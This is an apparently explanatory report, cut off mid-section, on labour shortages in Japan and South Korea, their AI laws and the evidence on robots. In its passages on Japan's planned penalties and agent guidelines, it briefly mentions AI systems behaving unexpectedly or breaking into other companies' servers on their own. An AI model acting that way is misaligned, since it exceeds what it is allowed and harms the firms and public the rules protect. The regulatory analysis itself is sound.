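# Labour Shortages and AI Regulation in Japan and South Korea

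## The shrinking workforce and the case for fast adoption

Japan and South Korea have ageing populations and low birth rates, and the number of people aged 15 to 64 is falling in both countries. Officials and companies there argue that this makes fast adoption of artificial intelligence (AI) and robots a necessity, and many add that regulation should stay light to avoid delaying it. The argument bears on two new laws, Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 and South Korea's AI Basic Act, which has been in force since 22 January 2026. The Japanese act set no fines for businesses, although in November 2026 the government outlined penalties for providers of advanced AI.

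People on all sides of this debate confuse the working-age population with the labour force. The working-age population is everyone aged 15 to 64, whether or not they work, while the labour force is everyone of any age who has a job or is looking for one. A 70-year-old security guard, for example, is in the labour force but not in the working-age population. In Japan the two measures have recently moved in opposite directions.

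### Population and labour force

Japan's working-age population fell from 77.4 million in 2015 to 75.1 million in 2020, according to the census figures in Recruit Works Institute's *Future Predictions 2040 in Japan*. Fortune (2026) estimates that it will fall by nearly 15 million more over the next two decades.

Births in Japan have fallen faster than the government's demographers expected. Births to Japanese nationals reached a record low of 671,236 in 2025, and the fertility rate, the number of children a woman can expect to have, fell to 1.14, according to Japan Herald's *Japan births, fertility rate hit record lows in 2025*. In 2023, the National Institute of Population and Social Security Research had projected that births would not fall below 680,000 until 2040. Births rose 0.4 percent in the first half of 2026, the first increase for those months in 11 years, according to Xinhua's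 *Births to Japanese nationals rise for 1st time in 11 years* (2026). But a child born in 2026 turns 15 in 2041, so these figures do not change the workforce of 2040 and matter instead for the decades after those the current argument covers.

In October 2026, 69.0 million people in Japan had jobs, the most since comparable records began in 1953, according to *就業者6900万人、1953年以降で最多 10月の完全失業率は2.4％で前月と同じ* (2026) from the news site 日本時事新聞. Xinhua's *Japan's jobless rate unchanged at 2.4 pct in Oct* (2026) gives seasonally adjusted figures of 68.79 million employed and 1.7 million unemployed, which add up to a labour force of about 70.5 million.

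Women and older people account for most of this. NLI Research Institute (2025) calculated from the official survey that the number of women in work rose by 520,000 in the year to June 2025, while the number of men fell by 20,000. People aged 60 and over made up more than a fifth of the labour force in 2022. By December 2025, 80.5 percent of the working-age population had a job, and the number of people outside the labour force had fallen for 46 months in a row, according to the Statistics Bureau of Japan's monthly labour force survey, *労働力調査（基本集計）*.

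More people are working in Japan than forecasters expected. *Japan's workforce will be 20% smaller by 2040* (Fleming, 2019), published by the World Economic Forum, cited an official estimate of 60.8 million for 2025, but 68.4 million people were in work that December. The estimate was of people in work and came from the pessimistic end of the official range. The article mistakenly called them "working-age people", of whom Japan still had over 75 million in 2020.

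How much further can participation rise? In JILPT's *2023年度版 労働力需給の推計（速報）* (2024), the Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training, a public research body, modelled the labour force to 2040 at the labour ministry's request. It started from 69.0 million in 2022 and ran three scenarios:

- With almost no growth in output per head, and participation stuck at its 2022 level, the labour force falls to 60.0 million.
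- With moderate growth and some further rise in participation, it falls to 65.4 million.
- With successful growth policies and many more women and older people in work, it falls only to 67.9 million.

The top and bottom scenarios assume the same demographic decline but differ by nearly eight million workers. So far, the labour force has been larger than projected in the top scenario, which has it reaching 69.4 million in 2030. But that path gets harder to follow, because it requires 90 percent of women aged 30 to 59 to be in the labour force by 2040, up from 80 percent in 2022, and 25 percent of people aged 70 or over, up from 19 percent.

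Japan still has untapped labour, but not a huge amount. In the third quarter of 2025, 2.09 million people outside the labour force wanted a job, and 710,000 of them were not looking because they saw no suitable work, according to the detailed edition of the Statistics Bureau of Japan's Labour Force Survey (*労働力調査（詳細集計）*). Another 1.97 million people had jobs but wanted more hours, so a head count can overstate how much labour Japan has gained.

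South Korea's decline started later and looks steeper. In December 2023, Statistics Korea, since renamed the Ministry of Data and Statistics, projected that the working-age population would fall from 36.7 million in 2022 to 16.6 million in 2072. The later years of that projection depend on births, which are now rising quickly. The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026) reports 218,896 births in the first nine months of 2026, up 14.3 percent, and a third-quarter fertility rate of 0.9. That rate is still far below the roughly two children per woman needed to keep a population stable, and these babies too will reach working age only in the 2040s.

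For now, older workers are keeping total employment in South Korea from falling. In October 2026, 29.18 million people had jobs, 139,000 more than a year before, even though the working-age population had shrunk by 308,000, according to the ministry's figures reported in *취업자 4개월 연속 10만명대 증가…청년 취업자 48개월째·40대 8개월째 감소* (김, 2026). Employment among people aged 60 and over grew by 196,000, more than the net increase. Women's employment fell slightly for a second month, and only 56.9 percent of women were in the labour force.

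The figures for young Koreans do not fit well with a simple labour shortage. The population aged 15 to 29 shrank by 141,000 over the year, but employment in that group fell by 196,000, the 48th monthly fall in a row. By the ministry's broad measure, which adds people who want work or more hours to the unemployed, 15.1 percent of the age group lacked enough work, about twice the national rate. South Korea broadly seems to have too few care workers and, at the same time, too few openings for graduates.

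### The forecast of 11 million missing workers

In March 2023, The Japan Times (2023) reported on a new study by Recruit Works Institute that projected a shortage of 11 million workers in Japan by 2040. The institute belongs to the Recruit group, a recruitment business, though Recruit Holdings' *Future Predictions 2040 in Japan* (2023) describes it as an independent research centre. Hitachi's president, Toshiaki Tokunaga, cited the projected shortage when he presented the company's robots and AI in September 2026, according to News On Japan's *Hitachi Turns to AI to Ease Labor Shortages*.

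The institute estimated the demand for workers from each industry's output, wages and working hours. It estimated supply by multiplying the projected population of each sex and age group by the share expected to be in the labour force. The model also adjusts wages and unemployment according to the ratio of job openings to applicants. The institute projected demand of 68.7 million workers in 2040 and supply of 57.7 million, which gives the shortfall of 11 million. Demand hardly changes because the elderly population, which relies heavily on care, medicine, deliveries and shops, keeps growing until 2042. Supply drops steeply from about 2027.

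Recruit Works Institute assumed that the economy would not grow significantly and that there would be no new measures to ease the shortage. More growth would raise demand for labour and widen the gap. The institute did assume that more women would work, with participation among married women aged 30 to 34 rising from 71.5 to 83.5 percent. It fitted its equations to data from before 2019 and used the 2017 national population projection, which put the working-age population in 2040 at 59.8 million. The 2023 revision raised that figure to about 62.1 million.

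The institute's simulation used older data and underestimated the labour supply. It put supply at 65.9 million in 2022 and about to level off, but the actual labour force that year was 69.0 million and has grown since. Demand has also exceeded the simulation, so the larger workforce does not refute the shortage. More people hold jobs in Japan today than the institute expected employers to want in 2040. Xinhua reports that employers still have 119 openings for every 100 job seekers, which indicates a tight labour market but gives little support to any particular figure for 2040.

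Recruit Works Institute used the official JILPT model as a reference for its method, but JILPT publishes no shortage figure. JILPT estimates how many people will be in work after supply and demand have adjusted to each other, so none of its scenarios has a gap. Its most pessimistic scenario has 57.7 million people in work in 2040, practically the same as Recruit's projected supply. The two bodies therefore foresee a similar workforce if things go badly, but JILPT assumes the economy shrinks to fit it, while Recruit measures how far that workforce falls short of the work people would still want done. Neither approach is wrong, but Recruit's 11 million is not a count of future vacancies.

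松岡 and 早川 (2026), of the consultancy Nomura Research Institute, made their own estimate in *人的資本経営に求められる労働需給将来推計* and also arrived at about 11 million, with the worst gaps in essential services and outside the big cities.

The breakdown by occupation is more useful than the total. The eight groups below account for 7.4 million of the missing workers.

| Occupation group | Workers missing in 2040 | Share of demand unmet |
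|---|---|---|
| Care services | 580,000 | 25.3% |
| Sales | 1,089,000 | 24.8% |
| Transport and machine operation | 998,000 | 24.2% |
| Construction | 657,000 | 22.0% |
| Health care | 816,000 | 17.5% |
| Customer and food service | 566,000 | 15.1% |
| Manufacturing | 1,124,000 | 13.3% |
| Clerical, technical and specialist work | 1,566,000 | 6.8% |

Office and specialist work has the smallest gap relative to demand, and Recruit Works Institute expected a surplus of 213,000 workers in this category in 2030. The largest relative gaps are mostly in jobs that involve lifting, driving, building or serving. In care, a gap of a quarter means that someone who needs a day centre four days a week can go on only three. Because software that drafts documents does little to relieve shortages in jobs such as lorry driving, the Japanese case for fast adoption strongly emphasises physical AI, meaning AI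 that controls robots, vehicles and other machines.

In a later guide to its work, Recruit Works Institute lists thorough mechanisation as one of four remedies, alongside useful activity that people take on outside their main job, small jobs for older people, and cutting wasteful work. It estimates that all four together would only delay the shortage until 2032, about ten years after the forecast was made.

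### The case as its proponents make it

The Japanese government makes its fullest case for fast adoption in *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026). This is the cabinet's plan under the AI Promotion Act, and it replaced the first version after about half a year. In it, the cabinet calls Japan, with its labour shortages in the regions, "precisely the country that must engage with evolving AI". A page later, it moves from need to payoff, saying that Japan can expect large effects from AI precisely because the shortages are serious.

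The ruling Liberal Democratic Party had made the same argument two months earlier. *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), by the party's digital policy group, argues that Japan's problems are so severe that automation will bring greater benefits there than anywhere else in the world. This is partly right, because a machine that fills an otherwise empty post adds output and displaces nobody, and workers have less reason to resist it. But severe problems only make a working machine more valuable. They do nothing to ensure that the machine works, so Japan's greater need does not show that it will benefit most.

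Both documents give reasons other than demography for adopting AI. The Cabinet Office warns that the gap between Japan and faster-growing countries in AI use and private investment had widened by 2025, links AI to defence and economic power, and wants Japan to avoid depending too much on any one country or company.

On regulation, the two documents are more balanced than the slogan of light rules suggests. The cabinet promises to "proactively and fundamentally review" laws and guidelines that affect AI, but it also lists cyberattacks, unclear responsibility and effects on employment among the risks to manage. The Liberal Democratic Party group wants to replace the debate over more or less regulation with "designing trust" through rules, technical controls and public understanding. It also concedes that the change will bring unemployment, unstable wages and wider regional gaps, and asks for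 retraining and stronger safety nets. These concerns suggest that the party does not fully believe the simplest version of its case, that AI will only fill empty posts.

The Star's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026) reports that industry minister Ryosei Akazawa announced a goal of about 10 million robots by 2040 across 18 fields, including the newly added restaurants, food manufacturing and medicine. This target cannot be compared directly with the 11 million missing workers, despite the similar numbers, because one robot may save a few minutes per shift or replace several people. The ministry also hopes Japan will hold 30 percent of the world market for physical AI by 2040, according to Fortune.

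Automation reduces the need for some workers, but this programme increases the need for people with AI and robotics skills, who are also scarce. The ministry projects that Japan will need 4.98 million such people by 2040 but will have 1.72 million at the current pace, according to China Daily's *Japan projects shortage of 3.26m workers in AI, robotics by 2040* (2025).

Labour shortages give companies a reason to adopt AI and also help some of them sell it. A 2024 Reuters/Nikkei survey, cited by Fortune, found that the shortage was the main reason Japanese firms were turning to automation and AI. Hitachi, whose president cites the 11 million figure, sells systems meant to ease it. The telecoms company KDDI plans to supply them too. News On Japan's *KDDI Plans 1,000 AI Robots to Tackle Labor Shortages by 2030* reports that the company announced in October 2026 that it would invest 30 billion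 yen and supply more than 1,000 AI robots to shops, warehouses and factories by fiscal 2030. This is a serious commitment for one of Japan's largest companies, but it amounts to only one ten-thousandth of the government's target.

South Korea's case for fast adoption rests mainly on international competition, with demography as a supporting reason, whereas in Japan the two carry more equal weight. President Lee Jae-myung, who took office in June 2025, has made it a national goal for South Korea to become one of the world's three leading AI powers, a goal that a country with a stable population could pursue just as well. The finance ministry's growth strategy of August 2025 did cite demography, presenting an economy-wide shift to AI as the way out of the slow growth that a shrinking population brings. The difference between the two countries matters for regulation because a fear of falling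 behind rivals is an argument for speed in every sector, not just in those short of workers, such as care.

### The argument in four steps

The argument that an ageing population justifies light regulation depends on four claims, all of which must be true. The Japanese cabinet and the ruling party argue mostly for the first two, which someone could accept and still want strict rules.

1. **Workers are short.** The test is whether particular occupations and regions have posts that stay empty, even at better pay, and services that people go without. A national total for 2040 cannot settle this.
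2. **AI and robots can do the missing work.** This holds if machines in care homes, lorries, shops and building sites save staff time at the same quality, outside demonstrations and at a price that small employers can pay.
3. **Regulation delays them.** Here the evidence would be employers or developers who hold back because of legal duties, and who would not have held back anyway because of cost, weak technology or a lack of skilled staff.
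4. **The delay costs more than the harm that regulation prevents.** This calls for a comparison, sector by sector, between the care, deliveries or output lost while a safeguard takes effect and the injuries, unfair decisions or other damage that it averts.

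## What the two countries' AI laws require

Whether regulation delays AI depends on what the law makes companies do. Japan still requires very little of them, though it is now drafting penalties that would apply only to providers of the most advanced AI. South Korea's law contains wider duties, but its government has suspended most enforcement until at least January 2027.

### Japan's AI Promotion Act

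Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. Most of its 28 articles set out the state's duties. The government must support research, share computing facilities and data sets, train specialists and adopt an AI Basic Plan, according to Japanese Law Translation's English text, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related* (2025). The prime minister chairs a headquarters that coordinates this work, and all other ministers are members.

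Article 7 places the same duties on providers, which offer AI models or services, and deployers, which use AI in their own work. Both are to "endeavor" to become more efficient and create new industries through active use of AI, and both "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. The first duty encourages adoption and does not restrict businesses. The second is binding in form, but the act does not define cooperation or set a penalty for failing to cooperate.

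Under Article 13, the government writes guidelines that follow international norms. According to a Cabinet Office outline, these guidelines are meant to encourage voluntary efforts and include principles such as safety, fairness, privacy and transparency. The communications and industry ministries publish more practical guidelines for businesses, with a new version due in March 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026). The communications ministry has proposed separate measures for developers, providers and users of physical AI and of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. These include limiting a system's permissions to what it needs and stopping it when it behaves abnormally.

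Article 16 gives the state its power to check on companies. The government gathers information on AI, analyses cases in which improper development or use has infringed people's rights, and gives companies guidance and advice. It can also take "other necessary measures", but the act does not provide for fines, binding orders or inspections of premises.

Other laws still apply to AI in Japan. The Cabinet Office describes the act as an addition to criminal law and the laws for particular industries. For example, a hospital's diagnostic software still needs approval as a medical device, and a driverless lorry has to comply with road traffic law. The lack of fines in the AI Promotion Act is therefore a poor guide to how strictly Japan regulates care, health care and transport, which are among the sectors with the worst projected shortages.

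Japan's AI act does not mention population decline, ageing or a shortage of workers. Article 1 presents AI as a fundamental technology for Japan's economy and society, and Article 3 adds industrial competitiveness and national security. On its page about the act, the Cabinet Office justifies the law on the grounds that Japan lags in developing and using AI and that many people worry about its risks. The demographic argument appears instead in policy documents, above all in the AI Basic Plan. The Cabinet Office also used it in a presentation of July 2026, which lists population decline, weak investment and stagnant wages as problems that AI should ease. Japan's legislators therefore did not make the labour shortage a legal ground for light rules, and a later government could tighten the rules without changing the act's purpose.

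### The change to privacy law

Japan has loosened its personal information law, which binds companies. On 10 July 2026 the upper house enacted an amendment that lets companies use personal data for some AI development without people's consent, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026). The amendment also strengthens safeguards against misuse and sets penalties for companies that abuse the waiver.

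The Personal Information Protection Commission, which enforces the law, had published its design for the reform in January 2026. It would let a company pass on personal data without consent if the recipient used the data only to produce statistics, or for AI development that is treated as equivalent because it draws general patterns from the data. For serious violations, the commission proposed a financial penalty based on what the company had gained. The reform would therefore give developers easier access to data but increase what they could lose by misusing it.

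### Japan's planned penalties

The AI Promotion Act requires the government to review how the law is working and take any necessary measures. The Cabinet Office set up a working group for this less than 14 months after the act took full effect. Its seven members, led by a University of Tokyo professor, include lawyers, a computer scientist, the head of an AI company and a representative of Japan's main business federation.

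At the first meeting, on 28 October 2026, members identified gaps in the current law, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). One said that voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 worked in some cases but not in others. Another noted that the article presupposes that an infringement has already happened, so it is doubtful whether the government can demand a report when harm is only likely. Members also pointed out that industry laws mostly govern the use of AI, so no rules cover developing and testing models.

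On 11 November, the Cabinet Office proposed binding rules only for specific grave risks from AI above a certain level of capability. Existing laws and guidelines would cover all other systems and risks. The new duties would apply to companies that offer AI as a service. The Cabinet Office considered criminal law, industry laws and voluntary guidance largely sufficient for users.

The working group's draft outline of 18 November follows this approach, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). The risks it covers are the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected behaviour by AI that seriously disrupts society. The revised law would have five parts:

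- Providers must take measures to keep people safe from these risks.
- Providers must report serious harm and answer the state's demands for information.
- The state can recommend safety measures and order companies to take them.
- Companies that breach the reporting duty or an order face penalties.
- Japan's AI safety institute, which tests AI models, gets a larger role.

The draft limits penalties to companies that defy the state, so a provider with poor safeguards would be in breach of its duty but would not be penalised for that alone. According to IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Kyodo News report, the government would first recommend improvements, then issue an order if the company ignored the recommendation, and penalise the company only if it still refused. At the first meeting, members had also raised the possibility of emergency orders and immediate punishment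 where public safety is at stake, but the draft rejects direct penalties for how companies develop or use AI. Because the draft attaches penalties to the reporting duty in general, it is unclear whether the state could punish a provider for not reporting a serious incident when no one has asked about it.

The government is committed to light regulation, but it wants penalties partly because voluntary cooperation had failed in some cases. The draft acknowledges that some companies did not cooperate with government inquiries under Article 16, although it does not name them or describe the inquiries. This is direct evidence that the duty to cooperate is weak when a company chooses to ignore it. The draft also cites growing concern since the start of 2026 about cyberattacks, weapons and unexpected AI behaviour.

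The law would cover providers whose AI is capable enough to play a central part in causing serious harm and is used to a certain extent by people in Japan. Foreign providers that meet both conditions would have the same duties as Japanese ones. The working group has not yet set a threshold for either condition. Its papers compare the European Union's AI Act with US state laws such as California's. The AI Act presumes a serious risk once developers have used 10^25 calculations to train a general-purpose model, while the state laws start at 10^26, ten times as many. One member argued that Japan should also measure what models can do, because the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling.

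The draft puts the main responsibility on the provider of the original model and advises caution about giving the same duties to a company that builds that model into its own product. The working group is also considering an exemption for AI with a specialised purpose and little inherent risk. Many Japanese suppliers of software for shops, factories and care homes would probably benefit from one or both of these measures.

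On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel presented an outline of the bill. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reports that the bill requires providers of advanced AI to take measures against cyberattacks, apparently with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. According to IT之家, providers must make their AI refuse questions about attack methods or biological weapons, and must stop it from breaking into other companies' servers on its own. The penalties do not apply to people or businesses that only use AI.

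The size of the penalties is uncertain. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports fines of up to 100 million yen, prison terms of up to a year and on-site inspections, but the draft of 18 November set no maximum. The government plans to publish its full reform plan by the end of 2026, according to IT之家's *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施，拟修订法律应对拒不配合的恶意企业* (2026). Faisal reports that it wants to submit the bill to the parliamentary session that opens in early 2027.

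The revision would end Japan's purely voluntary approach to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) but would change little for other AI. The working group says that Japan does not need to change its basic policy of promoting AI, and that a single law for all AI risks would be inappropriate. Employers that screen job applicants with AI and warehouse operators that buy robots would have no new duties.

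### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act covers many more everyday uses of AI than Japan's planned revision. It applies to companies that develop AI or build it into products or services for others, but leaves out most deployers. An organisation that only uses an AI tool in its own work counts as a user and has no duties under the act. In its guidance, the Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the act, treats a hospital with AI diagnostic software as a user and its patients as "affected persons".

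The strictest everyday rules are for high-impact AI, which can seriously affect life, safety or basic rights. The act lists the relevant fields, including energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, transport, hiring, lending, public services and the assessment of schoolchildren. A provider must check in advance whether its product is high-impact, and can ask the ministry to decide. If it is, Article 34 requires the provider to:

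- manage the risks and protect users
- explain the AI's results and main criteria as far as technology allows
- have people oversee the system
- keep records of these measures.

The category is smaller in practice than the list suggests, because the ministry also considers whether a person makes the final decision. When the act took effect, officials said that vehicles that drive without human intervention were practically the only current example. Most AI that assists a nurse, a recruiter or a loan officer would therefore fall outside the strictest rules.

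The labelling rules affect far more companies. Providers must tell users in advance when a product relies on high-impact AI or generative AI (which produces text, images, sound or video). They must also label the output of generative AI, and the label must be clear to viewers or listeners if the output could be mistaken for something real. For other output, a marking that only software can read is enough if the company also informs the user.

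The act sets separate safety duties for providers of the most powerful models. The duties apply to models trained with at least 10^26 calculations, the same threshold as in California, that also meet the enforcement decree's conditions on how advanced and how risky they are. Providers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for responding to safety incidents, and report the results to the ministry. In January 2026, the ministry said that no model yet met all the conditions.

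The ministry can investigate suspected breaches and order a company to correct or stop them. Fines can reach 30 million won, less than a twentieth of the maximum that Faisal reports for Japan. They apply to companies that fail to tell users about high-impact or generative AI, ignore an order, or, if they are large foreign providers required to have a representative in South Korea, fail to appoint one. A company that neglects its other duties for high-impact AI is fined only if it then disobeys an order. South Korea's law and Japan's planned revision both give companies a chance to correct a breach before punishing them, except that South Korea can fine a company immediately for a missing notice or representative.

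The ministry announced a grace period of at least one year from 22 January 2026, during which it would not impose these fines and would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of human rights. The duties themselves already apply, and the ministry runs a help desk for companies that are unsure how to comply. Ordinary enforcement could begin on 22 January 2027 at the earliest, but the ministry set no end date for the grace period.

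The amendments to South Korea's AI law in force since July 2026 mainly promote AI adoption. They encourage public bodies to buy AI products and protect officials who do so in good faith. They also support access to AI for groups such as older and disabled people. The law's penalties are still suspended.

### The AI safety institutes

Each country has an AI safety institute, but neither can fine companies or give them orders. Japan's belongs to the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency under the industry ministry, according to Cabinet Office minutes. South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 within the state-funded Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. Each started with a few dozen staff.

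The Japanese institute evaluates the safety of AI models and advises on how to test them. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office made strengthening the institute one of six themes for revising the AI Basic Plan, and the working group now wants to expand the institute's role by law. Faisal reports that the institute would carry out technical assessments of whether a provider's safeguards are adequate. The government would then decide whether to issue a recommendation or an order, so the institute's findings could have legal consequences for the first time.

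In South Korea, Article 12 of the AI Basic Act gives the institute a legal basis for its work on risk analysis, evaluation methods and international cooperation. The ministry keeps the powers to investigate and punish. Companies may share more with researchers who cannot fine them, but Japan's experience with Article 16 suggests that some will share nothing unless the law compels them.

### Example: a monitoring system in a care home

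Suppose a care home uses bed sensors and an AI system that alerts night staff when a resident may have fallen. A local company sells the system, which it built on a general-purpose model from a large foreign provider. The table shows what the care home, the company and the model provider must each do under the two countries' AI laws.

| | Japan now | Japan under the planned revision | South Korea |
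|---|---|---|---|
| Care home | Cooperate with government measures; other guidance is voluntary | No new duties | No duties, because it is a user |
| Seller of the system | Same as the care home | Probably few or no new duties | Check whether the system is high-impact and, if so, manage risks, arrange human oversight and keep records; inform users if the AI is high-impact or generative |
| Provider of the model | Same as the care home | If the model is advanced and used enough in Japan, take safety measures, report serious harm and obey orders | Label generated content; meet the safety duties if the model passes the computing threshold and other conditions; appoint a local representative if large enough |

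In both countries, the care home's main obligations come from other laws. Whether or not it uses AI, it must care for its residents properly, protect their health data and answer for negligence. Japan's amended privacy law may let it give the seller recordings of residents without their consent to improve the system, but only if the seller uses the data for the permitted kind of development.

The Korean seller's system might count as high-impact if it is classed as a medical device, because medical devices are on the list of high-impact fields. But if it only prompts a care worker to go and look, the ministry could decide that a person is still in control and that the stricter duties do not apply.

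If the system missed a fall and the resident died, Japan's planned revision would probably not apply, because it deals with cyberattacks, terrorism and large-scale disruption. The family would have to rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law. They could do the same in South Korea, but a death is also one of the exceptional cases in which the ministry can investigate the seller during the grace period.

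## Whether AI and robots can fill the missing jobs

Companies in ageing countries buy more robots, but most of the evidence for this comes from factories. Many of the jobs that lack workers in Japan and South Korea are in care homes, lorry driving and construction, where machines have a much shorter track record.

### Ageing and factory robots

The main evidence that ageing leads to automation comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Demographics and Automation* (2021). Manual production work takes strength and dexterity, so people under 56 do most of it. In the paper's theory, these workers become scarce as a population ages, and their wages rise. A factory switches to a machine once the machine costs less than a worker for the same output.

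Suppose a welder costs $30 an hour and makes ten joints an hour, so each joint costs $3 in labour. If a robot could make the same joint for $3.30, the factory keeps the welder. If a shortage raises the welder's pay to $36 an hour, each joint costs $3.60 in labour and the robot becomes cheaper. Higher wages also give robot makers a reason to develop machines for tasks that only people could do before.

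Acemoglu and Restrepo tested whether ageing leads countries to adopt more robots. Across 60 countries, they compared the growth in industrial robots per thousand workers from 1993 to 2014 with the change in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to those aged 21 to 55 from 1990 to 2025. They included the later years because a robot lasts about 12 years, so buyers have to consider future ageing. Ageing alone explained about 35 percent of the differences in robot adoption between countries. When the ratio rose by 10 percentage points, a country added 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of about three. Migration could distort this result, since new technology may attract or drive away young workers. They repeated the analysis using only the ageing predicted by birth rates from 1950 to 1985 and found a similar effect.

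South Korea aged fastest and added the most robots. By 2014 it had 19.7 robots per thousand industrial workers, compared with 13.8 in Japan and 8.4 in the United States. The link between ageing and robot adoption does not depend on South Korea alone. Acemoglu and Restrepo name Japan as a leading example of their theory, but they left it out of their main analysis because the International Federation of Robotics had changed what it counted as a robot there.

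The study does not show that automation makes up for ageing. A 10-point rise in the ratio went with a 1.9 percent fall in output per worker, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero or positive. Industries that were easy to automate did pull ahead of the others as countries aged, by about 16 percent over 12 years for the same 10-point rise. Ageing had no effect on the use of computers, so the finding may not apply to AI software.

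Acemoglu and Restrepo did not look at safety rules or AI laws, so their study also does not show that automation needs light regulation. The closest factors they checked were labour-market institutions such as union bargaining and employment protection. Countries where these were stronger had more robots, presumably because such institutions make labour more expensive.

*Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2022) examines Japan using four decades of sales records from the Japan Robot Association. The price of welding robots fell much further than that of assembly robots, so carmakers, which do a lot of welding, saw a bigger drop in robot prices than electronics companies did. By comparing industries, Adachi and colleagues found that a 1 percent fall in robot prices increased the number of robots by 1.54 percent and employment by 0.44 percent. Robots made production cheaper,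 companies sold more, and the extra output required more workers than the robots had replaced. In local labour markets, one more robot per thousand workers raised employment by 2.2 percent, whereas Acemoglu and Restrepo had found a fall of 1.6 percent in the United States.

RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, notes that Japan's experience is unusual because it adopted robots very early and makes them domestically, so the result may not apply to South Korea. The result is also more reassuring about job losses than about shortages, because the employment gains were almost all in manufacturing, and a factory that hires more people after automating does not free anyone to work in a care home.

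### How much growth AI could add

Economists estimate the effect of a shrinking workforce with a simple formula:

*output growth = productivity growth + (capital's share × capital growth) + (labour's share × labour growth)*

The shares are the fractions of national income that go to owners of capital and to workers. A labour share of 60 percent is roughly typical of rich countries. At that share, if the labour force shrinks by 1 percent a year and hours per worker stay the same, output growth falls by 0.6 percentage points.

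In the AI Basic Plan, Japan's Cabinet Office cites a June 2026 projection that faster AI adoption will raise annual productivity growth by 0.2 percentage points. That would offset a third of the loss, and the fraction stays the same if investment adjusts too. Companies with fewer workers would invest less, raising the loss to one percentage point, but higher productivity would encourage investment and raise the gain to 0.33 points.

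But official forecasters expect a decline of less than 1 percent a year. The table shows the same calculation for the three JILPT scenarios for Japan's labour force, which was 69.0 million in 2022.

| Scenario | Labour force in 2040 | Average change per year | Loss of growth per year | Share offset by 0.2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no growth, participation unchanged | 60.0 million | −0.8% | 0.47 points | About two fifths |
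| Moderate growth and participation | 65.4 million | −0.3% | 0.18 points | All of it |
| Strong growth, many more women and older people in work | 67.9 million | −0.1% | 0.05 points | Almost four times over |

The best and worst scenarios differ by about 0.4 points a year, twice what the government expects from faster AI adoption. So the number of women and older people who work matters more for total output than faster adoption does. But AI's whole contribution could be larger, because the government's figure covers only the gain from speeding up adoption.

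The Bank of Korea's February 2025 estimate was more optimistic. It estimated that a shrinking labour supply would cut South Korea's GDP by 16.5 percent by 2050, and that AI could reduce the loss to 5.9 percent. The 5.9 percent figure matches the top of the bank's range for AI's effect, which was a 4.2 to 12.6 percent increase in GDP. At the bottom of that range, GDP would still fall by about 13 percent. Spread over the whole period, the range is equivalent to 0.15 to 0.45 percentage points of growth a year, which includes the Japanese projection.

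### Which jobs AI reaches

An economy can grow while some jobs stay unfilled. Japan's industry ministry forecast in early 2026 that by 2040 the country would have about 4.4 million more office workers than it needed. But it would be short of about 2.6 million people for on-site work, such as manufacturing and construction, and 3.4 million with AI and robotics skills.

The ministry's forecast seems to contradict that of Recruit Works Institute, which expected a shortage of office and specialist staff in 2040. The forecasts probably differ mainly because the ministry assumed AI would take over much office work, while the institute assumed no new measures. They also group occupations differently. If the ministry is right, AI will have its largest effect in the occupations where the institute found the smallest shortage relative to demand.

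Some surplus office workers could take the on-site jobs, and the government wants to retrain them. But a 50-year-old clerk in Tokyo may be unable or unwilling to do heavy work in another region, particularly for lower pay. *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) reports that care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, only 63 yen above the average minimum wage. Better pay would probably do more than AI to persuade office workers to take these jobs.

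In South Korea, AI may already be reducing the number of jobs for young people. The Bank of Korea reported in October 2025 that people aged 15 to 29 had lost 211,000 jobs over the previous three years, 208,000 of them in the industries most exposed to AI, such as programming and publishing. Over the same period, people in their fifties gained 209,000 jobs, including 146,000 in the exposed industries. The bank argues that this is because AI can do the routine, textbook tasks that employers give to juniors, while it makes the judgement of experienced staff more valuable.

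The concentration in industries exposed to AI does not prove that AI was the cause. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back as interest rates rose, and many Korean employers prefer experienced recruits. Even so, the figures do not fit well with the claim that AI only fills vacant jobs.

### The test case of elderly care

Recruit Works Institute forecasts that care work will have the largest labour shortage relative to demand. Eggleston and colleagues cite official estimates of a shortage of 570,000 care workers by 2040. Care work is physical and cannot be moved abroad, and the Japanese government has subsidised robots for it for more than a decade.

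The process that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe also works poorly in the care sector, because Japan's government sets the prices of publicly covered care. A home that cannot find staff cannot charge more to pay for higher wages or machines. Care has about twice as many openings per applicant as the economy as a whole, yet pay remains low. Since 2015 the state has tried to make up for this with subsidies, which in 2017 typically covered half the price of a robot, up to 100,000 yen.

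The best-known critic of care robots is the anthropologist James Wright, author of *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023). Wright spent seven months in a Japanese care home, which he describes in *Relatives and Robots*, an interview for AAGE, an association of anthropologists who study ageing. He observed how staff worked before any robots arrived, then followed the introduction of three: Hug, which lifts people; Paro, a robotic seal that responds to touch and sound; and Pepper, a humanoid that helped with recreation.

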